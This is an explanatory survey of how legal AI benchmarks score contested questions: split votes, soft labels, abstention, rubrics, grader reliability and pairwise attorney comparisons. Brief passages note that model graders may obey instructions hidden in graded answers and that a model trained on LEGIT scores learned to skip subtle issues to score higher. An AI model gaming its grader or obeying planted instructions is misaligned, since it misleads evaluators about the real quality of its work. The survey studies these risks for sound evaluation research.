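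The four datasets in the competition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None covered law. On the irony data, the best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.42, against 0.52 for a program that always predicted the most common distribution.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Courts with several judges produce vote shares without any extra annotation. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected the judges' votes from about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, with a separate vote on each article the applicant said the state had violated. Only about 7% of the 17,604 votes were split. In the seven-judge Chambers, about 60% of the splits had a single dissenter.

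The researchers trained LEGAL-BERT to predict from the facts whether the Court found a violation. They trained one version on the outcomes and another on the vote shares. They also adjusted the first version by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. The distance in the table is half the Manhattan distance, multiplied by 100. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

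| Version of the model | F1, unanimous | F1, split | Distance, unanimous | Distance, split | Distance, all | Calibration error, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes | 69.3 | 53.7 | 25.1 | 41.0 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| Vote shares | 67.3 | 46.2 | 24.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 | 22.3 |
| Outcomes, with temperature scaling | 69.3 | 53.7 | 37.2 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 3.0 |

Reporting scores on unanimous and split votes separately is useful here. The version trained on outcomes had an overall F1 of 68.0, but its score dropped by almost 16 points on split votes. The overall F1 mostly reflects unanimous votes, because the test set had 1,463 of them and only 112 split ones.

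Training on vote shares barely brought the model closer to the judges, and its F1 fell. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error and greatly reduced the distance on split votes, but increased the distance on unanimous ones. Xu and colleagues don't consider the scaled model better aligned with the judges, because scaling pushed its probabilities towards an even split whether or not the judges disagreed. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of probabilities before drawing conclusions from an average distance.

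A comparison supports their caution. A program that gave every case a 50% chance of a violation would have a distance of 36 on a 6–1 vote, 21 on a 5–2 vote and 7 on a 4–3 vote. On any split Chamber vote, it would therefore do better than the original model's average on split votes (41.0), although it uses no information about the cases. On unanimous votes its distance would be 50. This program would score well on a benchmark that contained only contested items.

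The model's uncertainty also did not track the judges' disagreement. By a separate measure of difficulty, split votes were harder for the model than unanimous ones, but among split votes that measure had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how evenly the judges were divided. A model can be unsure because it predicts poorly, even when every judge finds the case easy. The researchers tested only small BERT-type models, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

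*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) uses split votes to find hard questions for larger models. Its 500 questions come from US federal appeals in which one of three judges dissented, so each has a well-written opinion on each side. The instability it reports is a reason to be careful with probabilities from repeated runs. If a model sides with the majority in two runs out of three, the match with a 2–1 vote may be due to chance variation in its answers.

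### Accepting any expert's answer

All three models get full marks on the clause if the benchmark accepts any answer that at least one lawyer gave. This is reasonable in one sense, since no model gave an answer that all the lawyers would reject. But when even one lawyer dissents on a yes-or-no question, both answers count as correct.

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, tested a version of this rule on descriptions of legal problems that members of the public sent to Justice Connect, an Australian charity. An average of five lawyers read each description, chose the areas of law it raised and highlighted the words that supported each choice. The researchers then scored a model on finding those words, once against the words most of the lawyers highlighted and once against whichever lawyer's highlights gave it the highest F1.

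| | F1 against the majority | F1 against the closest lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on majority highlights | 53.0 | 57.1 |
| Random highlighting | 27.2 | 42.4 |

The more generous rule raised the trained model's score by 4 points and random highlighting's by 15, which narrowed the gap between them from 26 points to 15. The rule also uses a different lawyer's answers for each item, so a high score doesn't mean that the model reads problems as any one lawyer would.

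The rule works better when there are many possible answers and experts defend only a few of them. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests whether models can classify how a later judgment treats an earlier one. A model that answers "Criticized By" when the label is "Disagreed With By" loses the point, even though both labels are negative and a lawyer might not consider the answer wrong. A benchmark could accept both labels and still reject an answer that the later court followed the earlier judgment.

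Another option is to let the model give a set of answers. Its score is the number of answers that both the model and the experts gave, divided by the number that either the model or the experts gave. On the clause with the 4–3 split, the set "fair, unfair" scores 1 and either answer alone scores 0.5. On a unanimous clause, the set scores 0.5 and the experts' answer alone scores 1, so always giving both answers loses points there.

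### A "contested" answer

A benchmark can also label the clause "contested" and expect the model to recognise this. It then needs a threshold for how many dissents make a clause contested. If one is enough, a single careless lawyer can change the label. If the threshold is two, a clause with a 5–2 vote is contested and one with a 6–1 vote is clear.

The answer "contested" is a claim about the law or about lawyers, while abstaining means only that the model has no answer to give. A good model might abstain on a settled question of foreign law and label the notice clause contested with high confidence. *Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026), a prototype for Indian law, separates the two responses. If two benches of equal size disagree and no larger bench has settled the question, the system returns the status "conflict" along with both lines of authority. If it can't find support for an answer after two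 revisions, it abstains. Bose proposes measuring how often such systems detect conflicts, but the prototype covered only 51 Supreme Court judgments and can't detect conflicts with rulings outside them.

Benchmarks need to score abstentions separately from wrong answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which tests abstention on the holdings of cited cases, notes an argument that models guess because the usual grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Penalizing wrong answers changes that incentive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

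Offering "contested" as an answer might lead models to choose it too often. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions made models abstain on a large scale, even on questions they could answer correctly. A benchmark should therefore include plenty of clauses on which the experts are unanimous and report how often the model calls them contested.

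### Predicting each lawyer

A model can also try to predict how each lawyer voted, rather than the overall split. The error rate is the share of votes it gets wrong. If four of seven lawyers vote "unfair", a model that predicts "unfair" for all seven gets three wrong, an error rate of 0.43. A model that predicts the correct 4–3 split but assigns the votes to lawyers at random does slightly worse, with an average error rate of 0.49. To do better than 0.43, a model has to learn something about the individual lawyers, for example that one of them rejects every termination clause without a right of appeal.

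In the 2025 competition, how well systems did depended heavily on the dataset. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the best system had an error rate of 0.289, against 0.316 for always predicting the most common answer. No other system was significantly better than that baseline. On a dataset in which the same four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels, the best system's error rate was 0.12, against 0.35 for the baseline. Labels from a small panel of lawyers who each label every clause and give reasons would resemble the second dataset.

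The three best systems overall calculated their vote shares from their predictions for individual annotators. In the earlier 2023 edition, however, a model that learned each annotator's views did not beat a simple baseline on the official F1 and cross-entropy scores. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), which reports this result, argues that those metrics measured the overall level of disagreement and missed individual views.

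Predicting individual judges may be harder. Xu and colleagues note that Ruger and colleagues trained separate models for individual US Supreme Court justices in 2004. Xu's team considers a similar liberal-conservative analysis unhelpful for the Strasbourg court, whose judges come from 46 countries, serve limited terms and sit in changing groups.

### Legal projects that keep the disagreement

Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, had two law students read each of 162 privacy policies and its related documents, then independently answer 64 questions about it. The researchers met each pair weekly for ten weeks, correcting mistakes and rewording unclear questions until the inconsistencies stopped falling. They kept the remaining disagreements because they regard them as part of legal interpretation. The students agreed more often on questions where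 they felt more confident, which suggests that they could often tell which questions were hard.

The score is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the students' answers. With two students, an option's share of the answers can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein therefore spread a tenth of the weight evenly over all the options. For a question with three options, two matching answers become 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03, so the model scores best if it gives the other two options a small probability. A split between two options becomes 0.48, 0.48 and 0.03.

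The second task was to find the relevant paragraphs, and they counted a paragraph as relevant if either student had highlighted it. Two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3, did fairly well on simple questions, such as whether a policy contains a class action waiver. On questions where several provisions modify each other, the models were closer to random guessing.

*Annotators-in-the-loop* (Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which nine Italian lawyers divided 50 judgments on unfair competition into sections such as the parties' claims, the reasoning and the decision. The lawyers negotiated the guidelines together, but the project has no gold standard and no senior lawyer to settle disputes. Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.64 for sections and 0.48 for subsections. Judges often announce a decision in the middle of their reasoning, and some of the lawyers labelled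 such passages "decision" while others labelled them "reasoning".

Zanoli and colleagues wanted to preserve disagreements between annotators but had not yet decided how to score a model against them. Two or three lawyers labelled each judgment. Several lawyers complained about the annotation software, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to free-text answers to German law exams. Because exam graders disagree so much, it treats the grade for an answer as a distribution over plausible expert assessments. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The highest and lowest grades for a solution were 24 points apart on average.

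Nagl and colleagues used these grades to check an automatic grader, GPT-5.4 mini. Its grades differed from the reviewers' mean by 11 points on average but were not systematically higher or lower. In the replacement test that Marino and colleagues used for *AIReg-Bench*, the grader did well enough to replace three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but none on solutions written entirely by models. Both results are uncertain because there were so few reviewers and solutions.

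The leaderboard still ranks models by their average grade from GPT-5.4 mini, although that grader failed the test on model-written solutions, the only kind on the leaderboard. Regrading with five other models gave nearly the same ranking, so the order is less doubtful than the individual scores. On the 15 new exam cases, the top three models scored within 3 points of each other, a gap smaller than the margin of error for any of them.

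### Objections

Three annotators give a poor estimate of how expert opinion is divided. If 60% of consumer lawyers would call a clause unfair, a panel of three would be unanimous 28% of the time, and the clause would look clear-cut. Even a model that correctly predicted 60% would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.46 from the votes of three lawyers, 0.30 from those of seven and about 0.08 from those of a hundred.

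This noise does not always average out over many clauses. Suppose 90% of lawyers would call a clause unfair and three of them vote. A model that predicts the true figure of 90% has an average Manhattan distance of 0.29, while an overconfident model that predicts 100% has one of 0.20, where lower is better. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average is lowest for the model that predicts the true share, however few lawyers vote. It is therefore safer for small panels, despite its other drawbacks. Another remedy is for a large panel to label a sample of the items. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites ChaosNLI, which collected labels from many annotators for each item in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

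A vote share also doesn't measure legal merit. A 4–3 vote doesn't make a clause 57% unfair, and the three dissenters may have the better argument. In the Strasbourg data, judges were slightly more divided when the state being sued had a high democracy rating, and more divided when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group. The second difference is less certain than Xu and colleagues suggest, because their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 they report. If politics partly influences votes, a model that matches the votes will reflect that influence. Soft labels can still show whether a model identifies where experts disagree, but this doesn't establish that it reasons well about law.

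Mistakes can also be taken for differences of opinion. In the experiment with US judges, a benchmark that accepted any judge's answer would have accepted those of the 14 who relied on the driver's later address. Asking for reasons can reduce this risk. In the VariErr dataset, four annotators explained each label they gave, then all four judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid, producing 7,732 judgments on 1,933 explanations. A legal panel could count a dissent only if another lawyer read the reason and found it defensible. This takes more work than a vote, but a lawyer can spot a wrong address much more easily in an explanation than in a bare "yes" or "no".

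The experts may also be unrepresentative. Suppose seven company lawyers read the notice clause, and only two call it unfair. The model that is 60% sure of "unfair" now has a Manhattan distance of 0.63, and the one that is 95% sure of "fair" has a distance of 0.47, which reverses their order. Researchers can recruit lawyers from both sides and publish a score for each group. A model that predicts each lawyer's label might help, but the 2025 competition tested systems only on annotators whose earlier labels they had seen, so the results don't show that the systems could predict a new lawyer's labels.

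Finally, many users need one answer. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that soft metrics measure how well a model matches the human distribution, not the quality of the decisions it leads to. Suppose rewriting the notice clause would cost the platform €10,000 and losing a lawsuit over it would cost €50,000. Rewriting is then worth the money if the risk of losing is above 20%. If the platform treats a model's probability of "unfair" as that risk, it would rewrite the clause under both the 60% and the 95% model, although their distances from the lawyers' votes are 0.06 and 0.76. It would keep the clause under the third model, which puts the risk at 5%.

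But a single answer can hide a choice that the user ought to make. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the US judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of terms such as "landscaping" and "physically restrained". The paper argues that this approach assumes each term has one correct meaning, whereas a judge would ordinarily compare several definitions and justify choosing one. A model can make a recommendation and still disclose doubt, just as a lawyer can advise a client to rewrite a clause but add that a court might well uphold it. A benchmark could check the recommendation against the majority label and the stated doubt against the share of votes for each label.

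## Scoring the reasoning or comparing whole answers

A lawyer who asks a colleague about the notice clause wants reasons as well as a verdict, because the reasons show how far to trust the verdict. Soft labels and vote predictions score only the verdict. Researchers can instead check the reasoning against a rubric, or show lawyers two complete answers and ask which is better.

### A rubric for a disputed clause

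This invented rubric for the notice clause, which split seven lawyers 4–3, gives no points for siding with the majority.

| What the grader looks for | Points |
| --- | --- |
| The test in article 3: a term the parties did not negotiate individually, which causes a significant imbalance contrary to good faith | 2 |
| The strongest argument that the clause is unfair: the platform alone decides whether a listed reason applies, and users may lose purchases or an email address | 2 |
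| The strongest argument that it is fair: users have 30 days to save their data and move, and the list limits the platform's discretion | 2 |
| A missing fact that could change the answer, such as whether users can appeal or get a refund | 1 |
| A conclusion that follows from these points: "fair", "unfair" or "a court could go either way" | 3 |
| An invented rule or a misreading of the clause | −3 |

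Here is how three answers would score.

| Answer | Rubric score | Match with the majority label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unfair", without reasons | 0 | 1 |
| "Unfair", with the test and the consumer's argument only | 5 | 1 |
| "Fair", with the test, both arguments and a missing fact | 10 | 0 |

The second answer earns only one of the three points for its conclusion, because it never deals with the platform's best argument.

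Lawyers can still disagree about which argument is strongest or whether a conclusion follows. But a consumer lawyer and a platform's lawyer could agree that the 30 days are the platform's best point even if they reach opposite verdicts. A greater risk is that the rubric's author overlooks a good argument, which then gets no credit.

Under German examination law, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-text legal answers. A weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points than a well-argued one. Examiners also may not penalise the same error twice. Suppose a candidate wrongly decides that the parties negotiated the notice clause individually, and therefore concludes that article 3 does not apply. The examiner can deduct points for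 the first step, but not again for the second merely because it builds on the first.

Nagl recommends giving model graders rubrics with a separate path for each defensible solution. The grader would judge later steps against the answer's earlier decisions, and would flag any solution the rubric's author had not foreseen for a person to read.

### PLawBench: rubrics written by lawyers

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) prepared 850 questions on Chinese law, with about 12,500 rubric items, for *PLAWBENCH*. They recruited 39 practising lawyers and doctoral candidates who had all passed the national qualification exam. One expert drafted each case and a reference answer, a second reviewed the draft blind, and senior experts settled remaining disputes. Each question took about three hours. Professors at two universities later audited a random fifth of the cases.

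In 60 of the questions, the model plays a lawyer whose client has told a muddled or misleading story, and it must reply with a list of questions. It earns three points for asking about a fact that decides the case, such as whether a particular person signed a loan contract, and one for a minor detail. The model doesn't have to reach a legal conclusion, so lawyers who expect different outcomes could still agree on the score. This design suits disputes that come from missing facts.

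The 750 case analyses are much less open-ended. Each has a reference answer that gives a conclusion, the key facts, the reasoning and the relevant statutes. In one case, Lin Yue generates images with AI prompts and sues over a product that resembles them. An answer earns up to 10 points for first analysing whether the images are protected works and up to 10 for then analysing infringement. It earns no points for reasoning if it takes these steps out of order.

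Shi and colleagues say they score the logical progression of the reasoning independently of the final conclusion. But the points listed in the rubric favor one side. An answer is supposed to say that the images are intellectual achievements created by a human, a question on which courts around the world have differed, and that the defendants' designs had independent origins and looked significantly different. An answer that makes a good case for copying would therefore lose points for its reasoning.

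The instructions reinforce this by telling the model to give a clear affirmative or negative judgment and telling the judge model to apply "strict literal matching" without inferring anything the answer doesn't state. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that legal reasoning seldom has a single correct answer, and they asked annotators to ensure the reasoning was sound even where other interpretations exist. In practice, though, the rubrics for case analysis mostly accept only one conclusion.

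Rubrics are still useful for finding gaps in an answer that reaches the correct verdict. One answer about a divorced couple's lottery winnings scored 76.5 out of 80 from a judge without a rubric and 49 from a judge with one. With the rubric, it earned all 10 points for its conclusion but only 10 of 20 for the facts and 5 of 20 for the statutes.

To choose a judge model, Shi and colleagues had at least three experts grade each answer in a sample, and compared the models' scores with the experts' average.

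| Judge model | Correlation, case analysis | Correlation, drafting | Correlation, consultation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Each expert's grades had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the three experts' average, but that average included the expert's own grades. If the experts were equally good, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between any two of them, and of about 0.7 between a fourth expert and the average. Gemini, the chosen model, did at least that well. But even if Gemini and the experts agreed closely, they could all undervalue a defensible answer that the rubric left out.

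### LEGIT: rubrics taken from court judgments

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, extracted rubrics from Korean district court judgments instead of writing them. Their dataset, LEGIT, has 24,406 civil and administrative cases, including 300 for testing. A language model turns each judgment into a tree of issues, each listing a party's argument and the court's conclusion on it. The researchers checked and corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

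In one case, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The insurer must pay if the death was an accident, which requires an event that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on facts such as choking or an existing condition. The model under test receives the facts and the family's claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. A judge model then checks each issue in the tree.

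LEGIT scores an answer out of 10: 5 points for the court's final order, 2 for covering the issues and 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. An answer that discusses every issue but decides each one differently from the court, and so gets the order wrong, earns 2 points, while one that states the right order without discussing any issue earns 5, even if it was a guess. LEGIT therefore gives a well-argued opposing view less credit than the rubric for the notice clause does.

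Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by removing cases in which judges have discretion, which they identified by terms such as "negligence rate" and "compensation for pain and suffering". This filter does not remove disputes about evidence. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the cause of death was choking. The court disagreed, so o3 lost points. o3 may have misjudged the evidence, but a court's account of a death is not always the only reasonable one.

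To test the rubrics, two groups of lawyers, seven people in all, separately graded answers to 44 cases containing 300 issues. Krippendorff's alpha between the groups was 0.87, far higher than in most of the annotation studies where lawyers had to give their own view of the law. But these lawyers had an easier task, because they only had to check whether an answer mentioned an issue and reached the same conclusion as the court, without judging whether the court was right.

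GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers, with an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. Their mistakes were mostly too generous, because they treated similar legal concepts as the same. The models also agreed with each other more when they judged issue by issue than when they gave one overall grade from 0 to 10, even though they had the full court judgment for that grade.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to maximise the LEGIT score. It predicted more orders correctly and was right on more issues, but it discussed fewer of them. The researchers suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues, since a wrong conclusion on one issue tends to make the conclusions that depend on it wrong too. A lawyer advising on a contested clause would want those issues discussed, because they often decide the case.

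### Right answers with missing or wrong reasons

A correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused it. The other takes the waiver into account and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. Exact matching on the verdict gives both full marks.

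Zhao and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 904 prompts from each of six open models. The prompts covered policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions. Each question had a reference list of the conditions an answer had to decide, with the relevant rules and evidence. A language model extracted the reasons in each answer, and a program compared them with the list. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had an incomplete justification, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst.

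Some of the 40.2% of correct answers labelled incomplete may still rest on sound reasoning. An answer counts as incomplete if it stops at the first ground that settles the question, even if every step is right. It also counts as incomplete if it judges a condition differently from the reference, which may be defensible when the condition is vague. Three experts agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of a sample of answers, so labelling mistakes explain only part of the 40.2%. Explicitly asking the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the share by only one to two points.

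Model judges were poor at noticing these gaps. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 evaluators the question, the materials and the answer, but not the reference list. The 15 that were general language models also received a rubric explaining what a complete justification requires. When one correct answer had a complete justification and another did not, even the best evaluator would give the complete one a higher score only about 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 56%. A smaller model that the researchers trained on their labels reached 69%. A general description of good reasoning therefore helps a judge much less than a list of the points that matter in the particular case.

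Checking citations is simpler. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam, each with a verified answer and a governing provision. Liao prompted the models to reason step by step but didn't ask for citations, and they usually cited provisions anyway.

| Model | Right answer, provision missed: civil law | Right answer, provision missed: criminal law | Wrong answer, provision cited: civil law | Wrong answer, provision cited: criminal law |
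| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.1% | 42.4% | 2.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7% | 27.0% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 33.6% | 24.0% | 12.1% | 21.0% |

Some of the responses that missed the provision cited nothing. But 18% to 41% of all responses, depending on the model and the field of law, gave the right answer and cited only other provisions. Liao notes that some of those provisions may also have been relevant, and that a model can answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the other options. None of the four was a frontier model.

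In a further test on the civil-law questions, Liao added a sentence telling the models that they could leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. Three of the models then cited articles in only about 5% of their responses, down from between 71% and 90%. Their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so they evidently did not need to write down the citations to reach their answers.

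Some answers marked wrong still cite the governing provision. On a bar exam with verified answers, these are mostly mistakes in applying the rule. For a question about a clause's fairness, they would also include answers that cite article 3 and reach the minority's verdict, which may be defensible. An automatic citation check can confirm that the model found the right rule, but someone still has to read how the model applied it.

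*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* compares reasoning and prediction on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the facts with a plain prompt, with four steps of analysis written by a legal expert, or with steps that the model drew from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) graded how fully each answer carried out the steps, using the Court's own assessment as a reference.

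| Prompt | Students' grade (out of 5) | Models' grade (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps from the guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |
| No model, always "violation" | – | – | 77% |

The expert's steps improved the reasoning but not the predictions. With 22 cases, the difference between 82% and 77% is one case, so the experiment could not have detected a modest link between reasoning quality and prediction accuracy. GPT-5.4 also did at best barely better than always predicting a violation, so it showed little predictive skill that could be linked to good reasoning. The researchers add that a prediction can differ from the Court's ruling because the case is ambiguous.

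Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the Korean cases, where answers with higher reasoning scores were much more likely to predict the right order. The two results are compatible because a LEGIT reasoning score partly measures whether an answer reaches the court's conclusions on the smaller issues, which lead to the final order. The students in the Strasbourg study graded how thorough the analysis was, and a thorough analysis can support either outcome.

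### How consistently lawyers and models grade

Rubrics would solve little if graders could not apply them consistently. Nagl's survey reports a 1968 experiment in which 17 professors at US law schools each marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had an intraclass correlation of .58, meaning that about 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays rather than between the graders. The average of all 17 professors' marks reached .96. By the standard formula for averaging graders, three professors would reach about .81, so a small panel removes much of the noise.

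In a German study, 15 or 16 correctors each graded the same 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest scores for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. This gap overstates the typical disagreement because it compares the extremes among many graders. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen correctors would differ by about two points, which can still be enough to change a script's grade.

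Some of this variation has nothing to do with law. According to Nagl, longer answers, neat handwriting and legal jargon earn higher grades, and graders who know an earlier grade tend to give one closer to it. Rubrics improve agreement, especially when they are specific to the task and graders train with examples. But graders still differ in how strict they are and how they interpret the same criterion.

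Many evaluations of legal AI don't use enough graders to measure any of this. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had seven law faculty members grade essays by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, with one examiner for each subject. The average grade was 25.6 out of 100. Constitutional law answers scored far higher than civil law answers, but readers can't tell whether the models knew less civil law or the civil law examiner was stricter.

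Nagl finds that a rubric written for the task improves model judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else. But studies compare the judges with different references, such as one grader or the average of a panel, and rarely report how well the human graders agreed with each other. A model that agrees with a single professor at .58 may be as good as another professor, while one that agrees with a panel's average at .58 is probably worse.

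Model judges also have weaknesses. Their scores vary between runs, they favour long answers, and they may follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. A model trained against a judge can learn to write answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are good law.

Nagl found no study that tested whether a legal grader gives credit to a sound solution that departs from the reference, and none that tested follow-on errors. The first gap is the most important for contested items, because a grader could match the experts closely on ordinary answers and still mark down every well-argued minority view. Researchers could test this cheaply by having lawyers write a strong "fair" answer and a strong "unfair" answer about the same clause and checking whether the grader scores them alike.

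Nagl still considers the evidence good enough to use rubric judges in benchmarks and for feedback to students, but would use them only to assist the examiner when a grade counts. This view of the evidence seems too generous for benchmarks with many contested items until someone has run the test.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Comparing whole answers avoids the need to agree on how to award points. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at telling which of two things is greater than at placing one of them on a scale. Lawyers can likewise say which of two memos they would rather send to a client without listing what makes a good memo.

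Researchers then turn many such choices into a ranking. In one common method, the Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength s, and the probability that lawyers prefer system A to system B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If lawyers prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, A is three times as strong as B. If they also prefer B to C in 75% of comparisons, A is nine times as strong as C, and the model predicts that lawyers will prefer A to C in 90% of comparisons. It can therefore rank systems that lawyers have rarely or never compared directly.

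Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against pairwise comparisons in *JudgmentBench*. The 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, came from a private collection built by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed the rubrics. The researchers varied the prompt to get answers at three quality levels from Claude Opus 4.6. Practising attorneys, including some at major US firms, scored answers with the rubrics and also chose between pairs of answers.

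| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often the intended better answer won a pair | 54.2% | 66.9% |

The comparisons also took less than half as much of the attorneys' time, and the pattern was the same when models did the grading.

Attorneys picked the intended better answer in only 66.9% of comparisons, so the high rank correlation comes from combining many of them. Each task had about 51 comparisons, or 17 for each pair of answers if the researchers spread them evenly. If each of 17 attorneys is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The researchers had just as many rubric scores to combine, but the intended better answer scored higher barely more than half the time, so averaging helped much less.

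The result depends on how the three quality levels differed. An attorney with over 30 years of experience judged that the differences resembled those in real associates' work. But the prompts may have changed an answer's structure and style more than its legal substance. Attorneys notice such differences at once, but a rubric that lists points of substance may miss them. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rubrics they had and their own method of creating the quality levels.

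The experiment also doesn't cover contested questions. The researchers knew the right order because they had produced it themselves, but there is no right order when one good memo argues that a clause is fair and another argues that it is unfair.

### LegalBench2 and rankings for each attorney

In *LegalBench2*, Guha treats legal quality as a matter of degree and accepts that experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. The questions in the 2023 LegalBench, by contrast, had objectively correct answers. The new benchmark covers transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid, arbitration and other fields. For each task, several expert attorneys compare responses two at a time. Guha lists three research problems that the data could help address: building model judges that faithfully reflect attorneys' preferences, constructing a leaderboard for each attorney,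 and using the judges to train models. The abstract reports no results.

Separate leaderboards would show disagreements that a pooled ranking hides. Suppose six consumer lawyers always prefer model A's memos and four company lawyers always prefer model B's. A would win 60% of the pooled comparisons, which would look the same as if every lawyer slightly preferred A.

Sometimes no single ranking fits the majority's preferences. If one lawyer ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three models the same strength, just as it would if the lawyers had no preferences.

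Individual leaderboards need a lot of data, however. If an attorney would prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to distinguish this preference from chance with reasonable confidence, and ten models form 45 such pairs. The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer comparisons because it uses all of them together to estimate one score per model, but a leaderboard based on a few dozen choices would still be mostly noise. A model judge trained on one attorney's choices could supply more comparisons, if it learned the attorney's views and not just a preference for long answers.

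### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows which answer a lawyer prefers, but the better of two answers may still be bad. If both memos rely on a repealed statute, one still wins and can top a ranking, although no lawyer would send it to a client. To add an absolute standard, researchers could let attorneys reject both answers and report how often they do so.

Attorneys also may not notice a false authority unless they look it up. In the Japanese study, a law school graduate checked every law and precedent the models mentioned. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were wrong, as were 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. Those models are old and newer ones presumably do better, but a confident answer with an invented precedent could still beat a cautious one with none. Researchers can check separately whether an authority exists and whether the answer describes it accurately,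 because this is largely a factual task that doesn't require anyone to settle a contested point.

A ranking also doesn't record why an answer won. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that combined preferences are harder to break down or audit than rubric scores. Nagl prefers rubrics as the default for this reason, although comparisons did better in the experiment with attorneys. A developer who knows only that a model lost 60% of its comparisons can't tell what to fix, whereas a rubric could show that the model earned no points for the platform's best argument.

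On contested questions, a lawyer may also prefer a memo simply because they agree with its conclusion. When a consumer lawyer picks the "unfair" memo, the choice doesn't show whether they preferred its writing, its argument or its verdict. One remedy is to assign the conclusion in advance. Each model would write the best case for the consumer and, separately, the best case for the platform, and lawyers would compare only memos that argue for the same side. The two rankings would measure how well a model argues each position, but not whether it can judge which position is stronger.
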